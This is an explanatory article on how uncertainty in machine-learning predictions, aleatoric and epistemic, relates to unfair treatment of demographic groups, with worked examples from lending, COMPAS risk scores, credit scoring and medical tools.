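# How uncertainty in machine-learning predictions becomes unfairness between demographic groups

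## What are predictive uncertainty and group unfairness?

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to one of several classes, usually by computing a probability and comparing it with a threshold. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, and hospitals use them to identify patients who need further tests. Predictive uncertainty is how unsure a model is about its prediction for one case. It is high when the probability is near one half and low when the probability is close to 0 or 1. In machine learning, group unfairness is a systematic difference in how a classifier treats demographic groups. A credit model that rejects reliable Black borrowers more often than reliable white ones is unfair in this sense, even if its makers did not intend it to be.

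Predictive uncertainty is linked to group unfairness because it is seldom equal across groups. A lender may have few past borrowers from one group, or less complete records about them. Its model's predictions for new applicants from that group will then be less certain, or more confident than the data justify.

### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a bank gains 1,000 dollars on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4,000 dollars on a default. If a model gives an applicant a probability *p* of repaying, lending to her is worth 1,000*p* − 4,000(1 − *p*) dollars on average. This is positive only when *p* is above 0.8, so the bank uses that as its threshold. An applicant at 0.81 gets a loan and an applicant at 0.79 does not, although their predicted probabilities differ by only 0.02.

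The bank can mistakenly refuse someone who would have repaid (a false negative) or lend to someone who defaults (a false positive). Lowering the threshold gives fewer false negatives and more false positives. The decision shows only whether the probability was above or below the threshold, not its exact value or the reasons for it.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Two applicants can get the same uncertain prediction for different reasons. Suppose Ana and Beth both apply for a loan, the bank's model gives each a 0.5 probability of repaying, and the bank refuses both. Ana's 0.5 might reflect the fact that half of the people with files like hers repay and half do not. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or missing information in the data and would not be removed by more cases of the same kind. Beth's 0.5 might instead reflect a shortage of past borrowers like her,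 so that quite different models fit the bank's records equally well. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right and can be reduced with more data. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, distinguishes them with a thought experiment in which someone who knows the true probabilities exactly still faces aleatoric uncertainty but no epistemic uncertainty.

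A single probability cannot show which of the two lies behind it, so engineers collect several. In an ensemble, they train several models on the same task in different ways, for instance on different samples of the data, and run the applicant's file through all of them. A Bayesian neural network produces several probabilities from one network. Each of its weights (the numbers that an ordinary network learns in training) has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a fixed value, so every random draw of the weights gives a slightly different model and another probability for the same applicant. *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure* (Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues, 2023) uses such a network.

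Write $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for the probabilities from $M$ models and $\bar p$ for their average. For a yes/no outcome the total variance splits exactly in two:

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(p_m-\bar p)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The epistemic term is the variance of the models' probabilities, which measures how far the models disagree. The aleatoric term is the average of $p(1-p)$, which measures the uncertainty within each model's own prediction. The two terms sum to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, because the epistemic term is the average of $p^2$ minus $\bar p^2$ and the aleatoric term is $\bar p$ minus the average of $p^2$. Sale and colleagues worked out the properties of these measures for classification in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). With more than two classes,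 one treats each class as a separate yes/no question and adds up the results, as in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026).

With five models, the two applicants might look like this:

| | Probabilities from five models | Average | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beth | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.25 |

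Ana and Beth have the same averages and totals, but only Beth's case would gain from more data. Two of her five models put her well above the bank's threshold, so she would already have the loan if the bank had happened to use one of those. The models' predictions converge as training data grow, as *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) notes for the same formula in medical diagnosis. Beth's probability may then settle near 0.9 or near 0.1, and either would be a better basis for a decision than 0.5. More records of the same kind would not help Ana. A new kind of information might, such as her history of rent payments, because people who look identical in the current data might differ on that. Aleatoric uncertainty is often called "irreducible", but this means only that it can't be reduced with the features at hand.

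Many researchers measure the same split with entropy instead of variance. For a yes/no question, entropy runs from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when it is fifty-fifty. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average probability, the aleatoric part is the average of the models' entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two. Ana and Beth both have a total of 1 bit, but Ana's is all aleatoric, while Beth's is about 0.58 bits aleatoric and 0.42 bits epistemic.

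### Calibration

This only helps if the probabilities are accurate. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the applicants to whom it gives a 70% chance of repaying should repay. In symbols, $P(Y=1 \mid S=s)=s$ for every score $s$, where $Y=1$ means that the person repaid. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between stated and actual frequency across bins, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

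A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless, for example if it gives every applicant the overall repayment rate. It can also be calibrated for the population as a whole but not for a group within it. If 1,000 applicants have a score of 0.8 and 800 of them repay, the score matches the overall repayment rate. But suppose 900 of the applicants belong to a majority group and 740 of those repay, a rate of 82%. The other 60 repayments then come from the 100 minority applicants, whose rate is only 60%. Checking the score against the overall rate would not reveal this difference.

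### Group fairness criteria

A group fairness criterion requires some statistic of a classifier to be equal across groups. There are many such criteria, and counts from a real tool help distinguish the common ones. COMPAS, made by the American company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. For *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, where "higher risk" means any score above 4.

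| | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

In the formulas, $A$ is the person's group, $Y=1$ means that the person reoffended, $\hat Y=1$ means a rating of higher risk, and $S$ is the score. Each criterion is met when its value is the same for every group $a$. Calibration within groups also requires this value to match the score.

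| Criterion | Formula | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a)$ | 59% | 35% |
| Equal opportunity | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=a)$ | 72% | 52% |
| Equalized odds | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=a)$ for $y=1$ and $y=0$ | 72% and 45% | 52% and 23% |
| Calibration within groups | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a)=s$ | 63% of higher-risk, 35% of low-risk people reoffended | 59% of higher-risk, 29% of low-risk people reoffended |

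Demographic parity is measured from decisions alone. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) repeat two objections to it. The first is that a lender can satisfy it by choosing good borrowers in one group and more or less arbitrary ones in another, as long as the percentages match. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen unintentionally when the training data include few members of a group. The second is that demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever the outcome occurs at different rates in the groups.

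Hardt and colleagues propose equalized odds, which compares people who had the same outcome. For COMPAS, the share of defendants rated higher-risk must be equal across groups among those who reoffended, and also among those who did not. Hardt and colleagues argue that this moves the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can no longer benefit from a model that works well only on the majority. Equal opportunity applies the same requirement only to people with the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. The original definition codes the good outcome as $Y=1$, but in COMPAS $Y=1$ means reoffending. The comparison closest to the original definition is therefore among defendants who did not reoffend, of whom 55% of the Black defendants and 77% of the white defendants received a low rating.

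COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so calibration within groups applies to them in a looser form, which requires that the same score go with the same rate of reoffending in both groups. In the dispute with ProPublica, both sides had correct figures. The core of the defence was that COMPAS does fairly well by this standard. The critics pointed to the error gap, the difference between two groups in a classifier's error rate. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

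The conflict is a mathematical one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that in any group

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}),$$

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, $b$ is the base rate (the share of the group that reoffends) and PPV is the share of higher-risk people who reoffend, so two groups with different base rates and the same PPV cannot have both error rates in common. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the matching result for probability scores: calibration within groups is compatible with equal average scores for people with the same outcome only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

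The effect is large at realistic values. Chouldechova reports base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the Broward data. If both groups have a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35%, the formula gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

Perfect prediction means no predictive uncertainty, so the conflict is a product of uncertainty. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the scorer knows the true probability for every combination of features, so the remaining uncertainty is all aleatoric. More records with the same features will therefore not remove the conflict, though better features can reduce it.

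### Two datasets and their faults

Researchers have reused the COMPAS file ever since, despite its known faults. ProPublica linked scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in 3.75% of a sample of 400. The file's label is a new arrest, and using arrests as a proxy for offences is an example of measurement bias. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in assembling the file also inflated the two-year reoffending rate from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affects the false positive and false negative rates but distorts predictive values such as PPV. The error gap in the table is therefore more reliable than the row on calibration.

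The other standard dataset is Adult, which contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, counted more than 300 fairness papers that use it. Models usually do worse on disadvantaged groups, but on Adult a standard logistic regression is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% on Black people and 92.7% on women. Ding and colleagues traced this reversal to the cut-off. In 1994, 50,000 dollars was the 76th percentile of income overall, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women, so a model that predicts "below" for every woman is right nearly nine times in ten. When they moved the cut-off, the size of the fairness violations and the accuracy lost in repairing them also changed, so a result found only on Adult may depend on the 50,000-dollar cut-off.

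### The review that joined the fields

*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020), a review presented at a conference on AI, ethics and society in May 2021, brought together work on uncertainty and work on fairness. It argues that being transparent to the people a model affects should include reporting the model's uncertainty as well as explaining its outputs, which is what researchers had mostly taken transparency to mean. A doctor can follow a model's reasons for a diagnosis and still not know whether the model is reliable for this patient, which she could learn from an honest statement of uncertainty. Bhatt and colleagues insist that the probabilities be calibrated first, since a badly calibrated probability is false information.

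Bhatt and colleagues use a breast-cancer test as their running example. If missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for reporting a possible cancer drops to about 1%, so small errors in the predicted probability can change the result. Breast cancer is more common in older women, so the training data may include few young women. The model may then make more errors on young patients, and Bhatt and colleagues expect its epistemic uncertainty about them to be high.

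The review's central claim, based on cases like this, is that each kind of uncertainty is tied to a source of unfairness. Noisy features or labels produce unfairness through aleatoric uncertainty, while skewed sampling, where some groups are too rare or untypical in the data (representation bias), produces it through epistemic uncertainty. This distinction is useful in practice because each source has its own remedy. Developers can address noise by modeling it or finding a better measurement, and skewed sampling by collecting more data on the people the sample missed. They could also use epistemic uncertainty as a warning, by checking whether it is high on data that resemble the population the model will serve.

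Bhatt and colleagues base this argument on existing literature and report no experiment of their own that tests it. The diagnosis also requires measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately, and since 2024 several researchers have questioned whether that is possible.

### Can the two kinds be separated?

Part of the problem is that researchers define epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in conflicting ways. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has ruled out all but two models, one predicting a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. The variance formula above gives this case the maximum epistemic uncertainty, 0.25, because the two models disagree completely. Theorists who measure epistemic uncertainty by the number of candidate models remaining would put it near the minimum, since only two are left. For aleatoric uncertainty, consider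 a straight line fitted to a curve, which leaves some error however much data one adds. Those who take the straight line as given call this error aleatoric, while those free to choose a richer model call it reducible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes such contradictions to researchers using only two concepts for the many quantities they want to measure.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every method, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Some of this overlap is real, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but the researchers estimated that it accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They reduced the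 correlation to 0.15 by replacing the split with two unrelated estimators, one suited to each kind of uncertainty.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is the wrong test. If noisy cases really are also the rare ones, correct estimates must correlate. They changed one kind of uncertainty at a time instead. In one experiment they retrained models on anything from 1% to 100% of the data, which should lower epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty alone. In another they shuffled a growing share of the labels, which should do the opposite. The entropy split came through better than its main rival, and with an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet the epistemic estimates behaved as they should. The aleatoric estimates did not: they rose as the training data grew.

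That failure could distort comparisons between groups. De Jong and colleagues varied the size of the whole dataset, not one group's share of it, but if the same pattern holds for group shares, a well-represented group will look noisier than it is and a scarce group will look less noisy. An analyst who follows the review's scheme could then overlook real noise in the scarce group's records. For now, the epistemic reading deserves more trust than the aleatoric one.

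In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) showed that when this decomposition is applied to a finite number of models, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are impossible. With $N$ models, the two values constrain each other once aleatoric uncertainty falls below $1/N$ bits. For five models and a yes/no question, that includes every case in which all the models agree on a probability of 3% or less, which is common in screening tests. Christensen and colleagues also found that the epistemic share of the total shrank to about 20% in their largest networks and grew again when they added models to the ensemble. Epistemic values therefore depend on the size of the network and the ensemble as well as on the data, so they can be meaningfully compared between two groups only when both are measured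 with the same set-up.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate parts of a model to estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic part learns from avoidable prediction error, and the aleatoric part learns from lasting ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse. The method needs training data that show which cases are ambiguous, for instance because several annotators labelled each case and disagreed. COMPAS and Adult lack this information because they record only one outcome per person.

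## How does noise in the data lead to unequal treatment of groups?

A bank that wants to know whether an applicant will repay sees only her credit file, and a hospital sees a patient's test results and past bills rather than the illness. Such records are imperfect evidence, and the error in them is often larger for one group than for another. When it is, even an unprejudiced decision-maker who uses the records correctly will treat the groups differently. Economists described this effect in the 1970s and called it statistical discrimination.

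### Statistical discrimination

Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, applied the idea to hiring, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, gave it a simple form. An employer wants to know a worker's ability $q$ but sees only a test score $y=q+u$, where $u$ is random error that averages zero. If ability and error both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of ability is

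$$\hat q=(1-\gamma)\,\mu+\gamma\, y,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(u)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average ability in the worker's group. The weight $\gamma$ is the reliability of the test and lies between 0 and 1. With a perfect test $\gamma$ is 1 and the estimate equals the score. With a very noisy test $\gamma$ is close to 0 and everyone gets an estimate near the group average. This is sensible for the employer, since a very high score on an unreliable test probably owes something to luck.

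In part of his paper, Phelps assumed that groups differ in average ability, so workers with the same score can get different estimates. The economist William Spriggs objected to the whole concept. Quartz reported that he saw it as an example of racism entering economic theory, because it traces bigoted beliefs to observed differences between groups. His objection has less force against the version of the model in which the groups are equally able but the test is less reliable for one of them. Aigner and Cain found this version more realistic, citing evidence that the SAT, the American college admission test, predicted college grades less well for Black students than for white students.

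### A worked example

Suppose ability has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. The test's error variance is 0.25 in group A and 1 in group B, so $\gamma$ is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. A worker is qualified if her true ability is above 1, which is true of 15.9% of people in each group. The employer hires everyone whose estimated ability is above 1.

| Threshold of 1 | Group A | Group B |
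|---|---|---|
| Test score needed | 1.25 | 2 |
| Share hired | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Share of qualified people hired | 64% | 33% |
| Share of unqualified people hired | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Share of those hired who are qualified | 78% | 66% |

A qualified member of group B is about half as likely to be hired as a qualified member of group A, although the groups are equally able and the employer's estimates are correct on average for both. Nearly all of the harm falls on qualified people, because unqualified people in both groups are about equally unlikely to be hired. Unequal noise alone produces this error gap, since the groups have equal base rates, unlike in the COMPAS dispute, where different base rates caused the conflict between fairness criteria.

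If the employer lowers the threshold to −1, the pull towards the average helps group B. Its members now need a score of only −2, while members of group A need −1.25.

| Threshold of −1 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share hired | 86.8% | 92.1% |
| Share of people truly above −1 hired | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Share of people truly below −1 hired | 36% | 67% |

Noise therefore lowers a group's acceptance rate when a decision-maker selects a few people from the top, and raises it when the decision-maker rejects a few from the bottom. But a higher acceptance rate doesn't always benefit the group. In lending, for example, it means more people in group B borrow money they can't repay.

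These numbers depend heavily on the decision rule. Suppose the employer demands more certainty and requires an 80% probability that ability is above 1, just as the bank in the earlier example required an 80% probability of repayment. The employer will then hire 6.2% of group A and only 1.2% of group B, because high probabilities are harder to reach with noisy evidence. If the employer instead ignores the noise and hires everyone with a raw score above 1, it will hire 18.6% of group A and 24.0% of group B, because a noisier test produces more extreme scores. The noisier group is therefore at a disadvantage at high thresholds only when a decision-maker, or a model trained on outcomes, adjusts for the noise.

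### How much did economists think this explained?

Aigner and Cain doubted that statistical discrimination explained much of the pay gap in the United States. If employers pay each worker according to her estimated ability, workers from the group with noisier scores earn less than others with the same high score and more than others with the same low score, and both groups earn the same on average. An average gap appears if employers dislike risk and pay less to workers whose ability is harder to estimate. But Aigner and Cain thought that gaps of perhaps 10 to 30% between workers with equal schooling were too large for risk aversion to explain. Large firms can absorb the risk of a few bad hires, and employers who mind risk less would bid up the wages of underpaid workers.

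They also described a version with a cut-off, in which low scorers aren't hired and so don't receive the gains that would have gone to them. They thought this version fitted college admissions better than the labour market. A classifier with a threshold works the same way, so this version is central to automated decisions, even though it mattered least for wages.

*Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) reviews two later models in which the disadvantage is larger. In a 1996 model by Cornell and Welch, many candidates compete for a few places and the employer has more information about the dominant group. As the number of candidates per place grows, the probability that the dominant group takes every place approaches one. In a 1983 model by Lundberg and Startz, workers choose how much to invest in their skills before they apply. A noisier test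 rewards skill less, so the group with noisier scores invests less, in proportion to $\gamma$. With the reliabilities in the worked example, group B would invest 37.5% less than group A. The groups would then differ in real ability, and a later observer might mistake that difference for the original cause of the unequal treatment.

### The same noise for everyone

Noise can lead to unequal treatment even when it is the same for every group. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, studied linear regression under conditions that should favour fairness: unlimited data, correct outcomes, and the same true relation between features and outcome in both groups. They added the same amount of random error to everyone's features. The model's errors still differed between groups whenever the groups had different averages.

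The cause is again a pull towards an average. A regression that does not know people's groups pulls every prediction towards the average of the whole population, and this distorts predictions most for the group furthest from it. With a single feature, the gap between the groups' average errors is

$$(1-\gamma)\cdot|\beta|\cdot|\mu_1-\mu_0|,$$

where $\beta$ is the true effect of the feature, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the group averages, and $\gamma$ is the reliability of the feature in the whole population. In one of Khani and Liang's examples the outcome equals the true feature, the larger group averages 1, and a group half its size averages 4. With a noise variance of 1, the model overestimates the larger group by 0.27 on average and underestimates the smaller one by 0.55. If the outcome is an exam result, the better-prepared group loses. If it is a risk, the safer group looks more dangerous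 than it is.

Giving the model each person's group removes this gap, because each group gets its own baseline. But two people with identical true features then get different predictions if they belong to different groups. In the same example, their predictions would be 1.8 apart, more than half the distance between the group averages. When features are noisy, a developer can make the average error equal across groups or give people with the same true features the same prediction, but not both.

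Khani and Liang added noise to three real datasets to check the theory. In data on crime in 1,994 American communities, which they grouped by race, more noise widened the gap in squared error. Noise also widened the gap between white and non-white law students when race was not an input to the model. White students made up 86% of that dataset, so the overall average was close to theirs. The gap in squared error did not grow between male and female students, whose features were distributed more similarly. Khani and Liang concluded that neither more data nor a separate model for each group solves the problem. They suggested measuring the same feature more than once, which lets a developer estimate the noise and correct for it.

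### Noise in American credit scores

The largest real-world test comes from mortgage lending. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to property records and to data on their income and likely ethnicity. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among people who had applied for a mortgage.

A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem. Most rejected applicants had other debts, so Blattner and Nelson counted an applicant as defaulting if she fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. They measured the credit score's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random person who repaid above a random person who defaulted. The AUC was 7% lower for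 minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

Blattner and Nelson then tested whether the scoring model fitted minorities badly because it had been trained mostly on the majority, in which case retraining should help. They built their own models from up to 219 variables on about 365,000 applicants. They tried a separate model for each group and also tried giving the groups equal weight, but neither changed the gap meaningfully.

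Differences in the credit files themselves explained much more, roughly half of the accuracy gap. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which also makes a file less informative about the future. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans did not reduce it, and Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict.

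For a given scoring model, the uncertainty from a thin file is aleatoric, like Ana's in the earlier loan example. It can be mistaken for epistemic uncertainty because data is missing, but the missing data is about the person, not about other people like her.

To estimate the effect of the noise, Blattner and Nelson fitted a model of a lender who adjusts for noise as in the formula above. They estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others, close to the ratio of 2 in the worked example. If scores were equally precise for everyone, the gap in approval rates would shrink by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people who are worth lending to but whom lenders currently reject.

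The direct comparison of accuracy is stronger evidence than this simulation, which assumes normal distributions and lenders who know how noisy each score is. Blattner and Nelson also had to infer ethnicity from names and addresses, so some people are in the wrong group. Still, the two methods gave similar gaps in accuracy. The study also describes how the problem can sustain itself, because people who can't get credit don't build a credit history, which leaves their next application just as hard to judge.

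### A medical measurement with the group built in

A choice similar to the one Khani and Liang describe arises in medicine. For years, American doctors estimated kidney function from a blood test using a formula that gave a higher figure if the patient was Black. The formula applied a group average to every individual, so a Black patient could look healthier than a white patient with the same blood result. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to kidney transplants.

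A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Removing race stops these tools from treating patients with equal results differently. By Khani and Liang's argument, it can also bring back a gap in average error if the remaining measurement is noisy and the groups really differ in what it measures. Hospitals therefore need to check each tool separately. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026) gives hospital leaders criteria for when to keep race or ancestry in a model, rather than proposing a general ban.

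### When the label is wrong

So far, the noise has been in the features and the recorded outcomes have been correct. Correct outcomes let a model repair some faults in its inputs. Aigner and Cain note that if a test scores one group ten points too low, an employer who knows this can add the points back. A model can learn the same correction if its training data include each person's group and later performance. If the recorded outcomes are wrong, the model has no accurate outcomes from which to learn the correction.

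Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found such a case in a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The industry estimates that tools of this type are applied to about 200 million people a year. The tool was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its makers trained it to predict medical costs. Sick people usually cost more, but cost was a poor substitute for need when comparing groups, because Black patients had less access to care and the health system spent less on them at the same level of illness.

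At any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The tool was built to predict costs, and by some measures it did so accurately, so a developer who checked it only against costs would have had little reason to worry.

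The study became the standard example of measurement bias in medicine, but it did not resolve the problem. In June 2026, Obermeyer was still discussing the industry's progress in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a KFF podcast episode. Runquist wrote in November 2026 that American health systems were adopting AI faster than they were developing ways to detect unequal treatment, while the federal government was narrowing its requirements. He added that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients and much less is known about other groups.

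### How little label error changes the verdict

Criminal justice has a similar problem, because courts care about new offences but the data record arrests. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing matters much less.

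Fogliato and colleagues asked how many white defendants must have reoffended without being arrested for a conclusion about fairness to change. For simplicity, they assumed that nobody had been wrongly arrested and that the records of Black defendants were correct. They made no assumption about which white defendants had escaped arrest, and calculated the best and worst cases.

A small number of undetected reoffenders could undermine the claim that COMPAS scores mean the same for Black and white defendants. The tool passed a standard statistical test of this claim in the recorded data, but it would fail if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended undetected. That is less than 1% of the white defendants in ProPublica's file. When Fogliato and colleagues ruled out such extreme concentration in one score, 30 undetected reoffenders were enough to make the tool fail the test.

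Unrecorded reoffending can also make a tool look biased when it isn't. Fogliato and colleagues built a second tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. That finding would disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. In that case, a court that lowered white offenders' scores to correct the tool might introduce a bias.

The error gap in COMPAS is much more robust. Some defenders of the tool attribute the gap to different reoffending rates. If the true rates were equal, a further 12% of white defendants would have reoffended without being arrested. Applying the formulas of Fogliato and colleagues to ProPublica's counts then puts the true false positive rate for white defendants between 5% and 29%, depending on how the tool had rated the people who escaped arrest, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The false negative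 rate for white defendants would be between 37% and 60%, compared with 28% for Black defendants. Under these assumptions, both gaps remain regardless of how the tool had rated the people who escaped arrest.

### Does a wrong label show up as uncertainty?

Bhatt and colleagues give the medical cost study as an example of noisy labels, which their review classes as aleatoric uncertainty. That classification fits random errors, but not errors that mostly go in one direction, like those in the study.

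Suppose 20% of patients with a certain set of features have a disease, and the hospital sends anyone whose predicted probability of disease is above 15% for further tests. A model trained on plenty of data will learn whatever rate the records contain.

| Records | Probability learned | Aleatoric uncertainty, $p(1-p)$ | Further tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.20 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 10% of labels flipped at random | 0.26 | 0.19 | Yes |
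| Half of the sick recorded as healthy | 0.10 | 0.09 | No |

Random flips push the probability towards one half, so the measured uncertainty rises and gives some warning. Missed diagnoses push it towards zero, and the measured uncertainty falls by almost half. If the hospital misses the disease mainly in one group, the model will look more certain about that group than about the others, and it will wrongly deny its members further tests. (For a disease that most patients have, missed diagnoses can instead move the probability closer to one half and raise the measured uncertainty, but even then the figure does not show that the labels are wrong.)

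Measuring epistemic uncertainty doesn't reveal the problem either. Every model in an ensemble learns from the same records, so they all predict about 0.10, and more data makes them agree more closely. The models also pass a calibration check, because about 10% of these patients are recorded as having the disease.

One defense of the review's classification is that a doctor who knew the hospital missed half of all cases would see a "healthy" label as uncertain and could build that into a noise model. In this example, she would double the learned probability and get back to 0.20. But she would need to know the rate of missed cases in each group, which she can't get from the records. She would know the labels were uncertain because of her outside knowledge, not the model's uncertainty estimate.

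### Finding the error by other means

The most direct way to check a measure is to compare groups on a different measure of the same thing. Obermeyer and colleagues took patients with equal risk scores and compared how sick they were. The second measure must not have the same fault as the first. Diagnoses would be a weak check on medical costs if patients with poor access to care also go undiagnosed. Testing a random sample of patients from each group avoids this problem, because it finds illness in people who would not otherwise have seen a doctor.

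Where no better measure exists, an analyst can at least report how much label error would overturn the result, as Fogliato and colleagues did. They found that if 5% of white defendants offended but escaped arrest, the AUC of COMPAS for the white group could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, compared with about 0.69 on the recorded data. Their ranges are wide because they assume little about which offenders escape arrest. They suggest narrowing them with studies in which people report their own offences and research on wrongful arrests and convictions.

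Both checks require knowing what the label is. Many hospitals buy their models, and a vendor may describe a product as predicting "health risk" when it was trained on bills. Runquist advises hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors and provides a pre-purchase audit checklist and sample contract clauses. For this kind of error, the most useful question for a vendor is exactly which recorded outcome the model learned to predict, and who is likely to be missing from it.

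## How does a lack of data about a group lead to unequal treatment?

Representation bias can arise even when every record is accurate. If a group is rare in the training data or its sample is unrepresentative, decisions about its members are based on weaker evidence and depend partly on who happened to be included.

### From few cases to wrong decisions

Suppose that 85% of applicants of a certain kind would repay a loan. A bank with a threshold of 80% should lend to them, but it doesn't know the true rate and has to estimate it from past borrowers of the same kind. With 2,000 past borrowers, the estimate will almost always fall between 82% and 88%. With only 20, the estimate could easily be 75%, and the bank would then refuse everyone of this kind. The table shows how often the bank makes the wrong decision, both in this case and in one where only 75% would repay and the bank should refuse.

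| Past borrowers of this kind | Chance of refusing when 85% would repay | Chance of lending when 75% would repay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 23% |
| 200 | 3% | 4% |
| 2,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A classifier with many features has the same difficulty, even though it does not estimate a separate rate for each kind of applicant. When there are few applicants of one kind, many different settings of its weights fit those cases about equally well, and the sample determines which settings training produces.

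Errors caused by a lack of data differ from those caused by noise. Noise affects each person's test result separately, so a noisy test overrates some members of a group and underrates others. A model trained on a sample that happens to be unrepresentative makes the same mistake about all similar people until someone retrains it. The direction of the mistake is also hard to predict, since one bank's model may reject members of a small group too often while another's accepts them too often.

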